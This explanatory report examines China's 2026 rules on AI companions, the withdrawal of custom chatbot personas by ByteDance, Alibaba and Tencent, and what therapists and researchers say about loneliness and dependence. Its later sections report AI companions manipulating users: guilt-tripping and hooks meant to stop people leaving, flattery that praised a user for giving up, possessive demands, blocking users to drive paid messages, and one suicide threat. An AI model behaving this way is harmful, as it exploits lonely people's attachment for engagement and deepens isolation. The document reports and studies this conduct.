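# Therapists' views on China's 2026 limits on AI companions and their effect on loneliness

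## What China restricted and what users lost

An AI companion is a chatbot with a lasting personality that someone uses for ongoing emotional conversation. China's first national rules on such services took effect on 15 July 2026. The rules set conditions on companion services but did not ban them for adults, although some coverage described a ban. Around that date Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, three of the country's largest technology companies, chose to remove the features of their general-purpose chatbots that users had relied on to create AI partners, friends and copies of dead relatives. Journalists then asked therapists whether the change would ease loneliness or deepen it.

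The companies removed custom personas, which are characters that users build inside a general chatbot. Chinese apps call them "agents", though elsewhere in AI the word usually means software that carries out tasks. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reported in *豆包智能体将于7月15日下线，官方建议提前完成备份* (2026) that users of ByteDance's chatbot Doubao could set a character's identity, tone, field of expertise and way of speaking, and that each character kept its own memory of past conversations. Many of these characters were unrelated to companionship. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, lists assistants and tutors alongside the role-playing characters and companions.

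Loneliness is the distress of having fewer or poorer relationships than one wants. Some people live alone contentedly, while others feel lonely in a marriage. Emotional dependence on an AI companion is reliance that a person finds hard to reduce and that crowds out other sources of support. Long hours of use can be a sign of dependence but don't establish it. Chinese regulators built their rules around emotional dependence but didn't define the term.

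### What the Interim Measures require

China's national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published a draft of the Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services (the Interim Measures) in the last days of 2025. It issued the final text jointly with four other government bodies on 10 April 2026. English summaries disagree on several clauses, so *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a complete translation by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, is a safer guide.

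Article 2 covers services that use AI to imitate a natural person's character, ways of thinking and communication style, and that offer the public in China continuing emotional interaction through text, images, audio or video. It exempts customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, as long as they involve no continuing emotional interaction. That condition is important for an app like Doubao, where a user may start with a study helper and come to confide in it over a few months.

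It is unclear how much emotional talk makes an interaction "continuing". In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) list the definitions of key concepts among the rules' shortcomings. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes a test that the legal scholar Hong Yanqing proposed while the rules were still in draft. An exchange would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three conditions: the system actively recognises the user's emotions, the result affects its replies, and it writes in a "structured empathetic style". Nine days before the rules took effect, regulators had still not released detailed standards, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026).

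Article 8 contains the central clause on loneliness. It bars providers from catering to users excessively, inducing emotional dependence or addiction and damaging their real relationships. Translations differ on whether dependence and damaged relationships are joined by "and" or "or". The Japanese translation and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, join them, which suggests that a provider breaks the rule only when both occur. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, an analysis on an American law and policy site, uses "or", so either would be enough. Article 10 adds that providers may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users psychologically or induce dependence. Both articles apply to users of every age.

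Article 14 bans virtual partners, virtual relatives and other virtual intimate relationships for minors only. Providers need a guardian's consent before offering a child under 14 any other humanlike service. They must run a minor mode with time limits, periodic reminders of reality and controls for guardians.

The Measures contain no such ban for adults. Under Article 6, the state encourages providers to expand into companionship for older people. Singer and Sheehan report that the December draft had barred AI systems from imitating an elderly user's relatives. Regulators left that clause out of the final text. Chinese law therefore regulates but does not forbid an adult's AI girlfriend or a widow's AI copy of her husband. It gives extra protection only to minors and the elderly, and has no special provision for adults who are isolated or unwell. 董 and 汪 object that providers should also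 take users' mental condition into account.

Article 18 requires providers to remind all users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, a separate sentence of the article requires the provider to display a conspicuous notice that an AI produced the replies. Latham & Watkins combines the two requirements and wrongly says the two-hour reminder applies only to dependent users. *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026), from the English-language Chinese news site Sixth Tone, makes the same mistake.

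Article 12 requires providers to ask users for their age and for a guardian or emergency contact. If a user shows extreme emotions, the provider must generate calming replies and encourage the person to seek help. If the user clearly signals suicide or self-harm, the provider must offer assistance and promptly reach the contact. The draft also required a human to take over the conversation at that point, but the final text does not.

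A provider must conduct a safety assessment and file it with the provincial regulator when it launches a humanlike service or adds functions to one, and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers how the service handles users in crisis, how long people spend on it and how old they are, among other things. It has no separate heading for emotional dependence, as Just Security points out, though that is the harm that prompted the rules. App stores must check the assessment before they list an app. Fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when someone's life or health has suffered, but regulators can also order a provider to suspend new registrations or stop the service.

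The rules include very little about how a service should end. Article 20 requires companies to notify users in advance, or to make a prompt announcement if advance notice is impossible, but it sets no minimum notice period. Article 16 lets users copy or delete their chat records, but no clause requires a company to let them move a character to another service.

Officials gave emotional dependence as the main reason for the rules. On the day they took effect, the state news agency Xinhua (2026) said they were aimed at curbing dependence on companion bots, and Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) cites a Cyberspace Administration official on the "sound development" of the services. Chinese policy discussions also cited the American company Character.AI, which a mother sued after her teenage son's suicide, Singer and Sheehan write.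 Many Chinese users suspect another motive, that the government wants more births and sees AI boyfriends as competition. Fu's Associated Press report *'I still miss him'* (2026) quotes Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer in Chengdu, as saying that any app "getting women too engaged to give birth in real life gets banned". This is an inference by users. The Measures contain nothing about births or marriage, and the experts Fu interviewed pointed to suicides in the United States and to a tradition of paternalistic regulation. The ban on virtual partners also covers only minors, which fits poorly with an aim of raising the birth rate. At most, the evidence shows that the concern for real relationships in Article 8 is compatible with such an aim.

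### Why the companies went further than the law

The companies could have kept custom personas for adults and added the required safeguards. Lv reports that some users argued for this and proposed real-name checks or paid access. 虎嗅's *字节阿里旗下豆包千问下架智能体 用户虚拟伴侣面临断连* (2026), a reprint from the Economic Observer newspaper, explains why removal was the easiest option. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users holds a huge, scattered collection of user-made characters. Users can coax even a work tool into emotional conversation, so the operator can't be sure which characters the rules cover. Lawyers in the article considered it very risky to run plain tools and humanlike characters under a single system of controls, and thought it safest to move the characters into a separate app. ByteDance already had one, Maoxiang, built around conversation with personas.

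On 26 June the Shanghai branch of the internet regulator announced that it had removed more than 14,000 offending agents in the first phase of a campaign, and it had briefed nearly a hundred major platforms on the coming rules, according to *突发！豆包、千问：将下线智能体功能* (2026), a report in the business daily 每日经济新闻. A year earlier the same branch had summoned the makers of the companion app Zhumengdao over suggestive content that harmed minors.

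Money may also have been a reason for the shutdowns. In *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), the internet commentator Liu Dingding suggested that the companies wanted to spend less on a business with limited commercial prospects. Figures in 虎嗅 fit this explanation. Once a provider excludes people looking for pornography, at most about 30 per cent of the remaining users come back the next day, and few of them are willing to pay much. This evidence is circumstantial, but it means that one cannot infer from the shutdowns how much the law required.

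The companies did little to clear this up. ByteDance told users that it was making "product function adjustments", and Alibaba said it was withdrawing humanlike characters from its chatbot, Qwen, for feature upgrades and maintenance. Lv writes that both companies cited uncertainty about the new rules, but the notices, as reproduced in the Chinese press, do not include that reason.

### The shutdowns

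Tencent went first and removed the companion feature from its Yuanbao assistant on 30 June. For the other two apps the published dates conflict.

ByteDance issued its notice for Doubao on the evening of Friday 3 July. IT之家's story is time-stamped 22:21 that night, which rules out the Saturday date that TechNode's *ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen to shut down AI agent features* (2026) gives for both companies' notices. Lv's date of "June 3" is evidently a mistake. Alibaba probably issued its notice for Qwen on Saturday 4 July, the date reported by Stanciuc and 每日经济新闻, although 虎嗅 dates both notices to 3 July.

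The discrepancy over Qwen's cut-off matters more, because it affects how long people had to say goodbye. Alibaba sent two messages, both reported by 每日经济新闻, which ended humanlike characters and anything users had built themselves on 10 July, and all agent functions on 15 July. Most reports give only the later date, but someone with a companion on Qwen had until 10 July, about six days. At the cut-off, Alibaba closed access to the character's settings and all past conversations. It advised users to copy or screenshot anything they wanted to keep before then. The Interim Measures contain thin provisions on notice and copying records, but these did not yet bind the company because the measures took effect only on 15 July.

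Doubao users got twelve days' notice before their characters stopped replying on 15 July, and they could read and save old conversations until 15 October. ByteDance said that after that date it would handle the data under its privacy policy and users could no longer view or recover it in Doubao. Ma and Zhang and other sources describe this as permanent deletion, which is plausible but goes beyond the wording that IT之家 reported.

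ByteDance directed users to Maoxiang, where they could make new characters. It offered no way to move a character together with its memory, according to *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026), an essay by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. Some reports call this change "migration", which overstates what users could do.

According to the same essay, copying the text across was a poor substitute because a persona's apparent personality comes from several layers of software at once. The user's description defines the character, and the language model determines how it forms sentences. A memory system selects pieces of old conversation and feeds them back in, and safety rules limit the replies. A saved log contains only what the character has already said, so it can't reproduce how the character would answer next. Users who rebuilt their characters on Maoxiang or other apps found that the voice, manner of speaking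 and memory had changed.

The essay appeared on 15 October, the day of the deadline. No published report establishes whether ByteDance erased the data, gave anyone more time or restored any characters. Tencent announced a further cut on 8 October, according to *腾讯元器将于 11 月 9 日停止服务，所创建智能体将不再可用* (杨, 2026). It would close Yuanqi, its platform for building and distributing agents, on 9 November and keep data export open until 9 January 2027. Tencent gave "business adjustment" as the reason. Yuanqi also hosted agents that answered customers on companies' accounts, so its closure is weak evidence of a further retreat from AI companionship.

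### Two users

Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (September 2026) has the fullest portraits of people who lost a companion. Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate from Kunming, had spent most of two years talking to Scaramouche, a character from the video game Genshin Impact whom she had recreated on Doubao. She began as a stressed undergraduate and was soon chatting for more than five hours a day, imagining him beside her on the way to a café or as she walked home late from the laboratory. She credits him with pulling her out of a spiral of self-doubt and teaching her not to mind when people were unkind.

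Li knew the end was coming. She had long taken screenshots of each day's conversation, and on the last day she and the character went back over shared memories, such as watching fireworks and cooking together. Afterwards she felt hollow. She looked for him in similar characters she built on other platforms, but each one disappointed her. She told the reporter that she understood the companies' business and regulatory reasons but objected to the bluntness of the decision, saying, "The platform's decision effectively ended our relationship."

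Chen had built a copy of her former boyfriend in November 2025 because she wanted to talk to him and could not. She entered his background, personality and verbal habits, and uploaded recordings of his voice. By the shutdown, she and the copy had exchanged more than 35,000 messages. She thought of their chats as the two of them in a parallel universe, and at first they let her say things she had held back. Then the chatting became what the article called an addiction, and she clung harder to the past instead of moving on. The copy also grew less like him. It was more attentive than he had been and always available, and she came to value it above her real memories of the relationship. When ByteDance switched it off, she joined a group campaigning for users' rights, tried Maoxiang, and paid for another copy on a different platform. She would still gladly pay to have the original copy back.

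Both women told their stories to a journalist, and the article mentions no clinical assessment of either. Even so, their cases support different sides of the argument about loneliness. Chen's comes close to emotional dependence as defined above, because she struggled to stop using the copy and it displaced something, if only her memories and her recovery from the break-up. Li spent more time each day with her companion than most people spend with their friends, but her account gives no sign that she lost any friends because of it, and she believes it did her good. A limit designed for users like Chen would also have applied to Li, and the shutdown hurt both women.

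No published figure shows how many users lost a companion. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026 and Qwen about 166 million, according to Just Security, and by June Doubao had reached 382 million, but those totals include everyone who used the apps for tasks such as checking a recipe or drafting an email. The last known count of Doubao's agents is from May 2024, when there were more than 8 million and the app had 26 million monthly users. That count doesn't show how many people had companions, because some users had made several agents and others never wanted company from theirs. Tang, a woman in Tianjin whom Sixth Tone also interviewed, used hers to write dialogue for characters she had invented. Fortune wrote in the headline of Fu's report that "millions" of Chinese were suddenly bereft, but nothing in the article supports that number.

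## What TechRadar's therapist said in July and August

The idea that therapists welcomed the shutdowns also comes from a headline. TechRadar's *China is banning AI-generated companions to encourage users to form real-life relationships*, a July news story by Rowan Davies, had a headline that ended "therapists think it's for the best". TechRadar's *Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful*, an interview by Becca Caddy published on 17 August, seemed to point the other way. The only therapist quoted in either article is Amy Sutton of Freedom Counselling in the UK, so the contrast between the headlines is not evidence that therapists were divided.

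### The July article

Davies quoted from an interview Sutton had given TechRadar in May, before the Chinese rules took effect. The interview was about Mimi, a British user who had turned to ChatGPT as a form of therapy for her mental health problems and fallen in love with it.

Sutton said that Mimi's situation felt like "a failing of human services" and didn't show a benefit inherent in the technology. She described companion apps as "designed for maximum engagement – to keep users subscribed and enthralled". She also said that "ChatGPT was not designed to be a therapeutic intervention". In these statements, she didn't mention China or say whether anyone should take a companion away from a person who already has one.

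Her complaint about engagement comes closest to supporting the rules. She objects to product features designed to keep users returning and subscribed, and the Interim Measures forbid providers to make emotional dependence a goal of their service. But she could object to those features without wanting the product deleted. Her remark about human services is, if anything, a reason against deletion. If Mimi went to ChatGPT because she couldn't get enough help from people, losing ChatGPT would leave her with the same shortage.

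The shutdowns were also a poor response to the complaint about engagement. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its dedicated companion app. Sutton criticized companion apps as a class, so by her reasoning some users may have moved to a product designed more to keep them engaged.

According to the opening summary of TechRadar's July article, the rules forbid AI tools to "induce emotions", but the clause Davies quotes later concerns emotional dependence. He also presents China's falling birth rate as the clear reason for the law, though that is only a suspicion. He recounts the case of Yan Yongqi, a 19-year-old student who lost her AI partner of more than a year and told Bloomberg that she had felt unable to go on living. A therapist would have to consider a reaction like that before calling the change "for the best", but the article includes no comment from Sutton on it.

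### The August interview

Caddy put the question that the July headline had seemed to answer, and asked Sutton whether governments should ban AI companions.

Sutton started with the reasons people want AI companions. Communities have lost places where people used to meet, and services that might help lonely or distressed people are underfunded. She had made the point about failing human services in May, and now applied it to AI companions in general. She treats them as a response to existing loneliness, which leaves open whether they make it better or worse.

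Sutton then argued that a ban might push the problem elsewhere. If the need remains once the product is gone, people will look for another way to meet it, which may be no safer. Li and Chen both looked for replacements on other platforms after losing their Doubao characters, though two cases are too few to show how common this was. Her argument also depends on how good the alternatives are, because a ban that pushed people towards a friend or a counsellor would have done what its supporters hoped.

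Sutton also thinks that companions can do some good. The headline of the August article quotes her: "Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful". The user can have this experience without the machine understanding anything. She added that a companion can let someone practise being vulnerable. A person who expects ridicule or rejection might first tell a chatbot something difficult and later manage to tell a friend.

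There is some evidence that this kind of practice can work, at least with a product designed for it. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) describes a Stanford study of autistic adults who rehearsed conversations with Noora, a specialised chatbot, and developed empathy skills that carried over into their dealings with people. Noora's designers meant it for rehearsal, not to replace anyone.

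Sutton's main reservation was that current commercial companions don't help users to leave. Good therapy prepares the client for its end, but a company that relies on subscriptions loses income when a customer no longer needs its product. Practising vulnerability with a chatbot is of limited use to a lonely person who never tries it with anyone else.

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, studied 16 young adults who were, or had been, in a romantic relationship with an AI. Participants said the relationship had taught them social skills and made them more confident about future partners. Some also compared it to a drug they couldn't quit and said it had left them less interested in romance with people. These are the participants' own impressions, and the study had no comparison group, so it can't show what the companion caused. It does suggest that the benefit Sutton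 hopes for and the trap she worries about can occur in the same relationship.

Caddy drew conclusions of her own in the article that are easy to mistake for Sutton's, such as the line that removing companions exposes the gap underneath. That line builds on what Sutton said about lost meeting places and poor services, but goes further. Sutton explained why people want companions and warned of what a ban might do, while Caddy described the effect of taking companions away. Quoting her line as a therapist's finding gives it a clinical authority it doesn't have.

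### Whether Sutton changed her mind

Sutton's statements in May and August are consistent. In both she blamed a shortage of human help for the demand and criticised companies for building products that keep people using them. By August she had also said that companions can help some users, which is compatible with thinking they are badly designed. She favours regulation and doubts that bans work. She appeared to have reversed her position because the July headline presented her criticism of an industry as several therapists' approval of a government's action.

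Caddy asked about a ban, and the Interim Measures don't ban AI companions for adults, so even Sutton's August answer isn't a judgment of the Chinese law. Someone with her views could support much of what the measures require of providers. Her doubts apply more directly to the shutdowns, because the companies' decision had the effect of a ban for adults who had companions on Doubao or Qwen, regardless of what the law allowed.

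Sutton's views may not fully apply to users in China. She works in the UK, where lost community spaces and underfunded services are common complaints. China may have similar gaps, but her comments about Britain aren't evidence that it does. A young woman in Kunming may have turned to a game character for reasons that a British counsellor rarely encounters. Therapists also tend to see people who have sought help, so they are unlikely to meet contented users. And one interview can't establish what therapists in general believe. Other clinicians have argued both for limits and against sudden removal.

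From a distance, a therapist can only describe how an AI companion might help or harm someone, in enough detail for researchers to test. If Sutton is right, many users in China who lost a companion will have moved to another one, and those who return to other people will mostly be those who had someone to return to.

### How many people use AI companions

Caddy cited figures of more than 70 per cent for adults and 72 per cent for American teenagers to show how widespread AI companions have become. Both figures are much higher than the share of people who have an ongoing relationship with a chatbot.

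The adult figure probably comes from a 2026 survey of people in the UK and the US by Walter Pasquarelli, an independent researcher affiliated with Cambridge University. Chen and Hiniker cite it as finding that 71 per cent of adults had some experience with "AI companions or chatbots", which would include someone who once asked ChatGPT for a recipe. Axios describes the survey much more narrowly, as covering chatbots used for companionship. The broader description seems more likely to be correct, since 71 per cent is about what one would expect for chatbot use of every kind. In the UK, a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC found that 58 per cent of people had used a large language model, the technology behind such chatbots.

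The teenage figure has a clearer origin, a Common Sense Media survey of Americans aged 13 to 17 announced in *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025). Press coverage such as The Star's *Three-quarters of US teens use AI companions despite risks* (2025) described companions as chatbots designed for personal conversation, on platforms like Character.AI and Replika. That definition leaves out homework help, but the 72 per cent includes everyone who had tried a companion even once. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) breaks down the answers from the 1,060 teenagers. Just over half used companions at least a few times a month, and one-third used them for social interaction, a category that included role-play and conversation practice as well as friendship, romance and emotional support.

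Two British surveys of adults used narrower questions. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), Enock and Margetts asked 2,002 people in December 2025 whether they had ever used an AI companion, giving character-based platforms such as Replika as the example. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) includes a survey of 2,028 people on what they used AI for, whatever the product.

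| Survey | What counted as use | Share | A stricter measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquarelli, UK and US adults, as cited by Chen and Hiniker and Axios | Some experience with AI companions or chatbots | 71% | Under 10% of 25- to 34-year-olds, the highest of any age group, felt an emotional bond |
| Common Sense Media, US teenagers | Using an AI companion at least once | 72% | 13% used one daily |
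| Enock and Margetts, UK adults | Using an AI companion at least once | 20.2% | About 1.5% used one daily |
| *Neural steering vectors*, UK adults | Using any AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% | 4% did so daily |

The daily figure for Enock and Margetts is calculated from their results. Of those who had tried a companion, 7.6 per cent used one every day and 31.1 per cent had used one only once or twice. These numbers may be too high for the country as a whole, because the researchers recruited through an online panel where 92.7 per cent of respondents had used a large language model, far above the Ipsos figure.

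In the two British surveys in the table, more people sought company from AI than used a companion app, because most of them got it from general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. Doubao and Qwen are also general-purpose chatbots, so a survey that asked Chinese users only about companion apps would miss many of the people the shutdowns affected.

Other recent surveys fall between these extremes, and again the wording matters. Elon University (2026) counted 27 per cent of American adults as companion users, but the qualifying uses included "to amuse or entertain themselves". *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that a third of the more than 16,000 young people Gallup surveyed around the world said they had an AI companion. A British survey of 750 people, described by Cambridge's Bennett School (2025), used a stricter measure and found that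 nearly one in 20 relied on AI for emotional support.

Sutton's argument is about people who rely on a companion because they lack other support, and the stricter measures of use give a closer estimate of their number. Four per cent of British adults is still around two million people. But daily use doesn't show whether someone is lonely, or whether the companion keeps them lonely.

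## The case that limits protect lonely people

Clinicians who favour limits argue that AI companions can make lonely people feel better in the short term but leave them more isolated in the long term. Few of these clinicians were discussing China's rules. On the day the Interim Measures took effect, *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, quoted Wang Zhechen, a psychology researcher at Fudan University, on why children and older people become attached to chatbots, but the report's praise for the rules came from legal scholars.

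Therapists and psychiatrists have said more about companions and chatbots in general. *Young Chinese workers are turning to AI for emotional support* (People's Daily Online, 29 September 2026), also from state media, quotes the clinical psychologist Xu Ke and Shen Jiahong, a registered supervisor with the Chinese Psychological Society, but doesn't mention the rules. In the United States, *Falling in Love With a Chatbot* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), by the psychiatrist Allen Frances and a co-author, discussed chatbot romance a month before China issued the final rules. Their arguments support the Chinese rules only if limits can prevent the harms they describe.

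### How comfort could deepen isolation

Xu warns of a "negative reinforcement loop". Negative reinforcement means that a behaviour becomes more frequent because it removes something unpleasant. Suppose a young man dreads lunch with his colleagues because he expects them to find him dull. If he stays at his desk and talks to a chatbot, the dread fades, and the relief makes him more likely to do the same tomorrow. He also never finds out whether his colleagues would have enjoyed his company, so he goes on expecting them to find him dull. Therapists often treat social anxiety by having clients enter the situations they fear, usually starting with an easy one, and see what happens.

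In People's Daily Online, Xu describes the later part of the loop, in which people who get less practice with others become less tolerant of disagreement and then rely on AI more. Shen's explanation starts with tiredness instead of fear. Working people have to appear calm and sociable all day, he says, and in the evening they lack the energy for relationships that require explaining themselves and taking risks. He calls the result "compensatory dependence" and thinks the danger begins when AI replaces other people instead of supplementing them. Someone who is only exhausted might go back to their friends if they had less work, and the social psychologist Xie Tian recommends in the same article that employers cut unnecessary overtime.

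A chatbot's constant agreement would harm users gradually. Friends and partners disagree, and someone has to give way or apologise. People who go through this often enough learn that a relationship can survive an argument. Frances and his co-author argue in Psychiatric Times that intimacy with a chatbot requires no patience or compromise, so it "may deskill heavy users" and reduce their motivation to form close relationships, but they offer no measurements of those skills.

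Chen Kehan, a Beijing therapist with 20 years' experience, described one such repair in Sixth Tone's *We Need to Talk About AI*. A client who had idealised her arrived early and found her haggling with a curtain installer. He told her he was disappointed. They spent a long time working through this and his resentment, and she came to believe that their real relationship had been sustaining him, not the idea of a flawless saviour. A chatbot that never disappoints its user can't offer that experience.

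Some AI companions even praise users for giving up. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) collected interviews and chat excerpts from young adults who had dated an AI. One participant told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard, and it replied that retreating was "a very smart thing to do". She came to trust its judgment more. Zhang Xinyu, a teacher in Urumqi who confides in AI about work, told People's Daily Online that she has become less patient. When people are slow to follow her point, she sometimes thinks she might as well ask AI.

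In *If I Can See You* (2026), an interview study about companions with virtual bodies, one participant thought that getting used to an AI's perfect responses could make people seem "harder to engage with", but also that such a companion might make users more patient with people.

Displacement can harm people even if their fears and social skills don't change, because an hour with an AI companion is an hour they can't spend with a friend, and after enough refusals the friend may stop asking. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, those who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. Once the researchers accounted for time with people, the remaining link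 between chatbot use and well-being was no longer statistically significant, as one would expect if displacement were the main route to harm.

The links were weak, however. A user one standard deviation above the average in intensity of use spent about 0.17 standard deviations less time with people. Zhang and colleagues measured time with people only at the second survey, so they can't show that it had fallen, and 63 per cent of the original participants had dropped out by then. They had firmer evidence that people who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship a year later, even after adjusting for initial companionship use. A rule that covered only apps sold as companions would miss some of these people.

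### Products that resist a goodbye

All of this could happen even with a chatbot whose maker wanted users to see more of their friends. Sutton complained that companies have the opposite incentive. Frances and his co-author make the same complaint, writing that a user who feels bonded to a chatbot is more likely to "stay, pay, and return daily".

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, looked at what happens when a user tries to leave a chat. They first found that users said goodbye to the chatbot in 11 to 23 per cent of conversations across three collections of real chats, and more often in long ones.

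The researchers then audited six popular apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a farewell from a prepared list. The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", but no human user sent them. Two of the researchers read 200 replies from each app and marked those that used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving. Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of replies did so, ranging from 13.5 per cent at Chai to 59 per cent at PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no such replies, so companies can evidently build companions that don't pressure users to stay.

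De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built for the experiment. Each participant then sent a farewell and received one of six randomly assigned replies. They could leave at once or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

| The companion's reply to the farewell | Average messages sent afterwards | Average time spent afterwards |
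|---|---|---|
| A plain, friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| A plea that it needed the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| A complaint that the user was leaving already | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| A demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| A hint that it had one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

Participants kept talking out of curiosity after the hint, and often out of anger after the cruder replies, rather than because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three-quarters of them the participant had repeated that they wanted to leave. In a later experiment, people who read the hint were no more inclined to quit the app than people who read a neutral goodbye, so a company that used this tactic, the most effective one, would risk little.

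An extra minute and a half with a chatbot doesn't make anyone lonely, and the experiments didn't measure loneliness or contact with friends. The participants had only just started using the companion. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* predicts that a companion's displays of need would make it harder for attached users to leave, but offers this as a hypothesis for future experiments.

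The accounts in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* show what such pressure can be like over months. One participant, a 20-year-old woman, used Maoxiang, the app ByteDance directed Doubao's users to. Her companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved him, and in a role-played lecture he became fixated on the male student sitting next to her. She came to think he might need company more than she did. Another woman's AI boyfriend blocked her whenever they argued, and she used up her free messages trying to win him back, then had to pay for more. So companions don't always agree with their users, but these quarrels are poor practice for repairing a friendship because the user does all the placating.

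Chen and Hiniker also report that a companion threatened suicide when a user tried to break up with it. A user had based the character on a mentally ill figure from a book, so the threat may have come from the role rather than a plan to retain customers.

The Chinese rules address this directly. When a user asks to stop, the service must stop immediately, and the provider may not obstruct them by continuing the interaction, according to *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (2026), a Beijing Review article on the state-run site China.org.cn. If regulators count a goodbye as a request to stop, most of the replies in the table would break the rule. This limit has more direct experimental support than any other in the Measures, and companies can comply without removing any companions.

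### What Chinese therapists see in clients who use AI

The therapists in Sixth Tone's article mostly described people who used general chatbots such as DeepSeek and ChatGPT as counsellors, not people who used chatbots with custom personas. Their reports are still relevant to avoidance and agreement. Chen Kehan recalled a young woman who said that six months of talking to DeepSeek had improved her condition. In person she was deeply withdrawn and struggled to connect with anyone, and she stopped coming after five or six sessions. The avoidance account predicts this pattern, though the article doesn't say how withdrawn she was before those six months.

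Another of Chen Kehan's clients fed an AI the transcripts of a dozen or so sessions, concluded from its analysis that her therapist disliked her, and ended the treatment. Other clients who once struggled to describe their feelings now arrive with long explanations in psychological terms. Li Yuting, the pseudonym of a part-time therapist in Wuhan, said sessions always feel as if three people are in the room. She has to separate what the client feels from what the chatbot suggested before she can start.

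Chen Kehan believes that AI may make vulnerable people more isolated by reinforcing their existing patterns. In a March 2026 post on the social media platform Xiaohongshu, she called for China to ban AI from psychological counselling. She wrote that AI gives people what they want, "even if what you want is poison", and was surprised by how many readers objected. Her proposal was stricter than anything in the Interim Measures, but it concerned treatment, not companionship. Li Yuting is more cautious and thinks therapists shouldn't rush to judge a client who is functioning well, but should help people understand how the technology works and its limits.

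The experiences of users in the article give some support to both sides of the disagreement. Wei Bo, who was diagnosed with depression at school, has spent up to 12 hours a day with ChatGPT. He has stopped seeing doctors and feels he no longer needs his prescribed medication, which would worry most psychiatrists. He also has a dog and works as a photographer, and he describes his experience as largely positive. Xiao Yun, a woman in her thirties with severe depression, grew deeply attached to Doubao. It blamed her husband for every argument she described, but it also praised her for leaving the house. In May her doctor reduced her medication. Therapists also have their own interest in the disagreement because they are losing clients to AI, which is the subject of the article.

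### Children and teenagers

Clinicians favour limits most strongly for minors. *The Dangers of the AI Companion* (Dawn, 2025), by the Sydney child psychiatrist Daniel You and two psychology colleagues, discusses companions in general, not China, and argues that under-18s should have no access to them. It says children are more likely than adults to treat a companion as real and to do what it says, and cites a study which found that children disclose more about their mental health to an AI than to a person. A companion programmed to agree is poorly suited to challenging what they say. The article adds that on Character.AI, users who reveal they are underage can role-play with chatbots that engage in grooming behaviour.

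The mechanisms that worry clinicians in adults should be stronger in children. An adult who stops practising compromise may lose some of the skill, but a 12-year-old may never learn it. A law also needs less justification to override a child's choice of company than an adult's.

Xu Gaoyang, a psychotherapist at Beijing Anding Hospital, said that noticeably more adolescents who rely too heavily on AI conversations are seeking help, according to *Heart meets bot* (2026), an article in the state media outlet Beijing Review. One 15-year-old patient at the hospital kept mentioning a "friend she couldn't live without". Her therapist learned that the friend was a chatbot only after persistent questioning.

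The same article describes a 2025 survey of 8,563 primary and secondary pupils by the China Youth and Children Research Center. About 62 per cent had used AI, and 35 per cent chatted with it or confided in it. Beijing Review says that 21.5 per cent of the young AI users "would rather talk to AI than to real people", which would be about 13 per cent of all pupils. Xinhua doesn't limit the figure to AI users and uses stronger wording, saying that the children "only wanted to chat with AI". The survey doesn't show that AI caused this preference.

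The Chinese rules are strictest for minors but still much looser than You and his colleagues want. They ban virtual partners and relatives for minors, but a 15-year-old can still have an AI friend. The girl at Anding Hospital could lawfully keep hers unless regulators decide that a friendship that intense counts as a "virtual intimate relationship". Wang considers older people prone to attachment too, yet the Measures encourage companies to offer them companionship.

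### Whether the isolation came first

The main objection to this case is that it may reverse cause and effect. People who already have nobody to talk to are the most likely to spend hours with a companion, and they would be lonely even without it. Clinicians rarely meet contented users, and they can't easily tell whether the loneliness or the chatbot came first because clients usually start using the chatbot before treatment. Surveys have the same weakness. The Institute for Family Studies' *Simulated Soulmates* reports that young adults who have both a human partner and an AI one tend to have less stable relationships and poorer communication. In remarks quoted by AfroTech, the study's lead author, Brian Willoughby, leaves open whether the AI weakens the relationship or people in poor relationships turn to AI.

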